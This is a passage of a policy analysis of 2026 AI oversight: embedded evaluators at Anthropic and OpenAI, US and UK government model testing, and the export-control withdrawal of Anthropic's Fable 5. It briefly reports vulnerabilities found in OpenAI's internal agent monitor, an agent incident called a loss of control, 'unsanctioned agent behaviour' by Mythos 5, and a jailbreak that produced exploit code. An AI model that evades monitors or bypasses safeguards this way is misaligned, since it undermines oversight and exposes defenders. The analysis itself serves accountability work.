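| Employees' statements | No attestation rule announced | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |

### Earlier investigations at OpenAI

METR and Redwood had already worked inside OpenAI that summer, and their experience suggests what the formal terms may mean in practice. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organization tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they used company devices that never left the premises.

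The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions but expected more openness in future evaluations. Apollo's agreement is an improvement in that respect. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Their findings applied to the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI kept expanding it during the exercise.

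The two nonprofits also investigated the Hugging Face incident. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They did not receive a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' actions until the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. This is a good argument for letting evaluators stay longer, because a report written after two days would have relied on incomplete records.

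METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of that report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by its findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted and redacted it.

### Are the evaluators independent?

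Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and control the access those evaluators depend on. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that this gives the companies leverage over what evaluators report. The companies say that evaluators control their own findings. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and criteria, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish. That protects the reports of evaluators who have access, but the companies still decide which evaluators get access.

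David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who doubt METR's independence from Anthropic, because METR grew out of an AI safety movement that has close ties to the company. METR replies that it takes no money from the large AI companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August. But METR also gets free access to models, which would be harder to replace than funding because only the developers can supply their unreleased models.

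Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward. thezvi considers its assignment close to ordinary contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Refusing the offer is evidence of some independence. Still, a company that studies OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's benefit does a different job from one that reports to the public, even if both are useful.

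### Can six people cover a laboratory?

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Regulators do this to spot dangerous behaviour early, because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticise Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks, he argued, get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee, and may spend most of their time keeping up with them.

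Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect and is talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. At OpenAI over the summer, two researchers found real flaws in three weeks, which is some evidence that small teams can be useful, but they were studying only one monitoring system. Six people examining a whole company can investigate the leads that seem most important, but if they find nothing alarming, that is little evidence about the parts they never reached.

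OpenAI's narrower assignments have an advantage here. Apollo's six researchers have four claims to assess, and at the end readers should be able to tell which claims the evidence supports. But OpenAI had to agree to the questions in advance, so a serious problem that nobody thought of in November could fall outside all four agreements. METR's team at Anthropic could investigate such a problem.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

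Several AI safety researchers have concerns about OpenAI's new safety program. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to the projects' narrow scopes and the lack of Slack access. Von Arx added that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, who can tell evaluators what they are overlooking. thezvi welcomed the four projects but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's primary job.

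OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a procedure for getting official statements about things they learn informally. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but in September Altman promised employee-like access, and OpenAI's own employees do not need approval for each colleague they talk to. Transluce's planned return in 2027 and METR's wider monitoring assessment would bring OpenAI somewhat closer to keeping that promise, if both go ahead.

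The dispute is sharper because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Another of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to do so after a public commitment.

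Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing employees over information-sharing, the dismissals may discourage others from talking to outsiders unless they are very sure what they are allowed to say. Staff on OpenAI's approved list have some assurance. An employee who is not on the list and wants to raise a concern has to expect that OpenAI will hear about the approach before the evaluator can discuss it properly. The researchers' public letter had asked for protection from retaliation, and METR had asked for private interviews, but the approved list leaves little room for employees to speak in private.

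### If the developer ignores a finding

A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or order it to change its practices, but METR and Apollo have no such authority. They can try to persuade the developer's staff and, if that fails, publish their findings, subject to redaction.

Publication works better for findings about broken safety commitments than for findings about security flaws. If METR concluded that Anthropic had broken one of its own safety commitments, it could report this in a few sentences that readers would understand, and Anthropic would have to answer in public. A full description of an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers, while a vague one would give readers no way to judge how serious it is. Anthropic could therefore reasonably redact the technical details, and if METR complained about the redaction, the public could not tell who was right.

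Researchers partly solve this problem for ordinary software by reporting a flaw privately and giving the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair it before they publish. An embedded evaluator could adapt this practice by announcing, when the period ends, that a serious finding remains unresolved, without explaining how to exploit it. For this to work, the evaluator would need the right to return and test the repair. METR and Redwood had not retested OpenAI's patches when they published their summary in October, more than two months after the exercise ended, so readers had only OpenAI's word that the patches worked.

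An evaluator can also take its concerns to people who do have power over the developer. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident in September. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea, which could let legislators read the evidence missing from METR's November report. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

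## Government testing in the United States and Britain

METR's team at Anthropic has roughly the same access as the company's own risk staff, but it cannot see classified information, and some dangers are hard to judge without it. If a model explains how to get past a difficult step in making a weapon, a private scientist can check the answer only against published work, which may omit that step. A government scientist with a security clearance may know the right answer, and may also know from intelligence reports where past attempts to build such a weapon failed. Similarly, an intelligence agency can test a model's hacking ability by checking whether it finds software flaws that the agency discovered and never disclosed, or by having it attack a copy of a network whose layout is secret.

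Governments can also use test findings to prepare their country's defences. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking, before its release in April 2026. About a week after Anthropic announced the model, the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) cited AISI's results and warned that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise.

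Neither AISI nor CAISI, its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, can make a developer hand over a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* suggests that AISI makes up for this partly through influence. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI has had less such influence and lost some of it in 2026.

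### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covered some of those developers. CAISI renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

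By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can learn little about what a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them, and someone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes.

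The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, meaning computers and rooms that the government has approved for secret material. CAISI needs these because test questions can contain classified information, such as a detail of a weapon. An official who typed such a question into a model on the developer's ordinary servers would disclose that information to the developer.

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, did not break the 40 evaluations down by subject or describe any weapons test, so the total doesn't show how many tests used classified knowledge or how thorough they were. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within six days of publishing it. White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order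 on the same subject, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It applies to any "covered frontier model" but does not define the term. Agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, decides which models qualify, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and defence officials.

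The threshold concerns hacking alone. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA). They have to consult the Commerce Department, but the order never mentions CAISI. Together they had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

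- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the first trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. A draft of the order had called for up to 90 days before public release, but industry representatives objected that this would slow their products down, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The signed order sets no minimum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply. The American maximum of 30 days is roughly equal to the European Union code's minimum of 20 business days.

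The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme could have gaps if major developers declined to join, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. A later clause in the order limits the disclaimer on licensing by preserving every power agencies already hold by law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used existing export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, and critics have since argued that testing had become licensing in practice.

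Under another clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that thinks the NSA director wrongly designated its model therefore cannot use the order itself to challenge the decision.

### CAISI stops publishing

Within days of the signing, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security a larger part in testing. Some of their colleagues resented this and thought the order had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI defended CAISI in talks with the administration. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, worried instead that overzealous testing by any agency would slow releases down.

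CAISI kept testing models internally, so the government still had the information, but the public and other researchers lost it. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter on 30 June asking the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible. Budd's argument was about competition as much as accountability. *CAISI Letter* credits the unit with showing publicly how leading Chinese models compare with American ones, and Budd expected more published research to help American companies build better models and benchmarks.

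The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the order. They completed the framework by August, but in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the unit still was not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* recounts that the White House pushed out one director, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job because of his ties to Anthropic, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. By November the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

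The request matters because CAISI's value to outsiders depended on it being a technical body. If its staff answer to political officials, even informally, a company that gets a bad result may wonder whether it reflects the model or the company's standing with the administration. Competitors would have the same doubt about a good result. Other researchers could check if CAISI published its methods and results, but it no longer does.

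### The secret framework and the lawsuit

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but did not release it. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that prominent organisations from the left and the right had jointly asked for the text.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, had already requested details of the scheme under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. On 1 September it sued four agencies to enforce the request. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group wanted the scheme's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. The group also asked the court to order the release of everything unclassified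 by the end of the month.

The government first handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described as revealing the framework only "very partly". In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to the framework, the documents naming trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for reporting software flaws. On 30 October the government refused all of it despite that agreement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

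An agency that withholds records in such a case must list them and give its grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which runs to 30 records and 60 pages.

| Records withheld | Pages | Date (2026) | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal advice |
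| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The list shows that officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the practice began before the rules were finished. The government drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers proposed names and officials approved them. The only record the government identified on its legal authority was a draft of an executive order from before Trump signed one. It listed no terms for GOLD EAGLE.

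The national-security claim seems to conflict with what officials had implied earlier, because that exemption protects only properly classified information. When the suit began, TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reported that the benchmark was classified but the framework was not. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by saying that even unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone. Officials may have classified the framework later, or classified only parts of it. A judge can check such a claim by reading the withheld records in private, but as of 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

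### Should the criteria be public?

The government argued in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is plausible for some of the material. A published hacking benchmark would show attackers which skills the NSA worries about most. It would also let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold without making it any safer. The names of companies with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone hoping to steal it.

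These arguments are much weaker for the scheme's rules. An attacker gains little from learning how long a review lasts, who takes part in the decision or how a developer can object. The order calls for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework. The government could keep the test questions secret and publish the seven pages with any sensitive passages removed, though it told Protect Democracy that it could not separate out any part for release.

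Critics want published criteria. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts the classified threshold with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. Developers can plan around public criteria, and outsiders can argue that they are set in the wrong place. TecnoAndroid warns that a definition of "covered" that is too narrow would let risky models through, while one that is too broad would swamp agencies that have already lost staff. The Brennan Center, in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), also doubts that the depleted agencies can oversee these risks.

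Allen fears favouritism, arguing that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies can release models and which customers can have them, and that this administration has used regulatory power to reward and punish companies before. Nothing made public so far proves that officials have used the framework this way. If they had, a company that waited longer than its rivals for clearance would have no published standard to compare its treatment with.

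*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a more general process called securitisation. Once officials treat a subject as an existential threat, they can justify taking exceptional measures, involving fewer people in decisions, and setting aside the usual expectations of debate and disclosure. This describes the American changes of 2026 fairly well. In May a civilian agency was announcing its agreements to the press, but by August the NSA controlled the threshold and the rules were secret. A threat can be securitised without being exaggerated. Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and a government that ignored this would deserve criticism too.

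### What a developer can see and answer

A developer that wants to dispute a classified finding needs to know how the testers reached it. An employee with a security clearance could read the file but could not explain the problem to uncleared colleagues who have to fix the model.

Very little is publicly known about how the American system handles this. The order directs agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. CAISI's agreements support information sharing and are meant to lead to voluntary product improvements, so developers presumably hear about some findings. But nobody outside the process knows whether a developer's cleared staff can see the classified questions, whether the developer can submit its own evidence, or whether anyone reviews the NSA director's designation of a model. The secret framework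 may cover some of these points, but the order itself provides no right of reply or appeal.

The one well-known case is not encouraging. According to *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, the Commerce Department cited an undisclosed national-security concern when it acted against Anthropic's models in June, and that concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak.

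Developers may have to reveal more than before. The Congressional Research Service expects that those in the scheme could face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Anthropic does not share its models' architecture even with METR's embedded team. The order promises confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but the research service warns that a federal store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data would attract attackers.

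When AISI described its first year, Britain had also not settled how to share classified findings. But AISI has no power to block a release, so a developer that cannot see the evidence behind an AISI finding can still release its model.

### The dispute over British access

AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests leading models, but American companies make most of those models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. Anthropic did not let AISI test the model first, though it gave access to similar American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

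Anthropic's stated reason was that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. A further explanation emerged later that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, summarising a Politico report. A senior American official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before its partners received them, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

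If that was the policy, it had not stopped AISI from testing Mythos, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before their release, perhaps because American testers had finished first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, played down the loss in a letter to a parliamentary committee, citing the Astra test and the institute's "trusted relationships" with developers.

Testing in the United States first makes some sense for a model that can break into computers, because each extra copy or account gives thieves another target while defenders are still repairing their systems. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones. If American defenders get several weeks to find and fix the flaws, and the model goes on sale soon afterwards, British defenders will have much less time to do the same.

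The block was brief. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its pre-release access. The Telegraph attributed the reversal to his lobbying. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan credited a summit with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together.

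If the request had stood, the US government might have been the only government to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models in time to influence a release. Its civilian testers had stopped publishing and its security agencies were using a secret threshold, so other countries would have had to trust its judgement. They could not have told whether a test that found no dangers meant the model was safe or that the Americans had tested only for dangers to the United States.

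A second government can catch problems that the first misses and may publish findings that the first would withhold. Britain's AISI published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. However, AISI is not always easy to hold to account. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer the House of Commons committee he chairs, and had then proposed a meeting during a recess when members were unavailable.

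The October reversal does not guarantee Britain access to future models. In the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that Parliament should ask whether the country has reliable, sovereign access to frontier AI. Asked how durable the new arrangement was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but AISI can still do so only if the developer agrees and the US government does not object.

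## The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and what courts can review

US officials helped test Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw it, along with Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public, with filters to block dangerous hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software.

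### Eighteen days in June

Officials had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did cite laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

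The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic had to work out the government's reasons largely by itself. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. The technique consisted mainly of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Outside and internal testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that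 applying the same standard to every company would stop essentially all new releases.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. The report had come from researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Anthropic's models. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. The company then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If those tests are sound, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

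Officials could still have had a reason to worry, because Fable 5 has the same hacking skills as Mythos 5 behind its filters, and a small failure of the filters might be a sign of larger ones. But the government never published that argument. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which would be a reason for delay even if Fable 5 had no jailbreak.

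Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes his letter, which listed the partners in an annex and let their foreign employees use the model. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

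By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments that month, so outsiders cannot compare Anthropic's summary with what the researchers found.

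The government attached conditions to ending the order, and they went beyond the one jailbreak that had prompted it. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic agreed to work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell them about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

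### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On the same day that Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the government had requested a limited preview and knew who the partners were. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report that the think tank cites.

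OpenAI described a request and did not mention a licence or penalties. The Center for American Progress argues that the company must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but a reasonable one, since Commerce had taken a competitor's best public model off the market two weeks earlier. The delay also fitted Executive Order 14409's call for early access for trusted partners, but officials applied that idea to GPT-5.6 a month before they finished the framework for it.

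### How one letter can withdraw a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. If someone at an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California, the rules can also treat this as an export to the colleague's country, called a "deemed export".

Commerce usually publishes its licence requirements, for example by adding a technology to a control list or a foreign company to the Entity List, which bars most exports to that company. It can also privately inform a single American company by letter that certain exports now need a licence. The company must then stop those exports until it receives one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent these "is-informed"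 letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, to control sales to particular customers in China.

The letter Anthropic received was far broader, covering every foreign national in the world. It also depended on an unsettled reading of the law. Fable 5's users send prompts and receive text, while the weights stay on the servers. Tech Policy Press notes that lawyers still debate whether existing powers cover this kind of access as a deemed export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. With such checks, a company that received a similar letter might be able to keep serving Americans.

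Transformer suspects the government would not have wanted that outcome in June. It thinks officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down.

Six days after the letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick about the department's action, asking for its legal authority, its technical evaluations and a description of its review process. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) called the action a significant new application of these powers.

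According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, testified at a House hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He insisted that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments.

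That testimony is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion. CAISI may have formed its favourable view of the safeguards only after 12 June, or it may have thought the model too dangerous even with strong safeguards. Publishing CAISI's assessment, with the details of the jailbreak removed, would show which explanation is correct.

### What a court could have reviewed

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. It could not have sued in the normal way, under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. That act lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or lack support in the evidence, but Section 4821 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts the government's export-control functions from its rules on notice and hearings and from its provisions on judicial review. Two exceptions concern penalties,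 so a company that defied a letter and faced a fine would have a right to a hearing, but it would have to risk prosecution to get one.

The exemption predates AI policy. National Academies Press notes that the export law of 1979 was the only major export-control statute with one. In 1991 the Administrative Conference (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, addressed the problem in a recommendation titled *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings*.

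A company can still argue that an agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but the standard is very demanding. Commerce put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, and the company argued that the part of the statute about the list did not mention human rights. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the argument. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, wrote that a challenger has to show that the agency plainly broke a specific, clear and mandatory limit in the statute. An ordinary mistake of law or fact isn't enough. He repeated the court's earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of a football game. Judges also defer to the government on foreign policy and national security, which makes the standard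 even harder to meet.

Under that standard, Anthropic's best evidence, comparison tests suggesting that Fable 5 had revealed nothing new, would have been almost useless because it challenged the government's assessment of the facts. Its argument that online access is not an export would have been somewhat stronger, because it concerns the limits of the statute. But the statute lets the secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit, and the court in the textile case read that clause broadly.

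Courts could probably still hear constitutional claims. Section 4821 removes review under only one statute, and the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions, or the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by acting without notice or a chance to respond. The textile company also made a due-process claim, but the appeals court did not have to decide it.

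Commerce's export regulations let a company ask the under secretary, within 45 days, to reconsider most decisions that directly harm it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it argues that a company in this position has no appeal. A challenged decision stays in force during reconsideration unless the under secretary suspends it, and the only deadline for an answer is "a reasonable time". In June, a request would have gone back to the department that made the decision, to Under Secretary Kessler, whose superior, the secretary, had signed the letter. It is also unclear whether the procedure covers a letter from the secretary.

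### Anthropic's lawsuits over its military contract

Anthropic did sue the government that year in another dispute, which was over the terms of a military contract rather than a failed safety test. The two resulting judgments are the best evidence of how American courts treat national-security decisions against an AI developer.

The Defense Department, which now also uses the name Department of War, had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (2026), President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary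 Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with it.

The department relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces deals with the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Section 4713 of the law on public contracts is broader and covers manipulation by "any person". The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the statutes have different routes to judicial review. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on 9 March, one in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

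Anthropic sued over the section 4713 decision before it had seen the full reasons. According to the brief it filed in Washington (Anthropic, 2026), the department's notice arrived on 4 March, but the written determination, dated 3 March, did not arrive until 19 March.

### What the two courts decided

Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March. In her ruling, which *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces, she found that Anthropic had received no notice or opportunity to respond. Government lawyers had suggested that the company showed subversive tendencies by questioning how the military used its technology and by criticising the government in the press. Lin called it "Orwellian" to suggest that an American company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government.

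In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing it was owed beforehand, and violated the statute (Northern District of California, 2026). She found the fear of sabotage hard to believe because officials had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. They had also kept negotiating a contract with the company immediately after the designation, and were still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos.

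The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start. On 8 April it acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as an urgent national-security interest that allows the government to shorten its usual procedures, but it refused to suspend the section 4713 decision. According to the summary of the order in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges thought court supervision of military AI during an active conflict would be worse than financial harm to one company. By 4 June the department had answered a request for reconsideration, and the exclusion remained in force.

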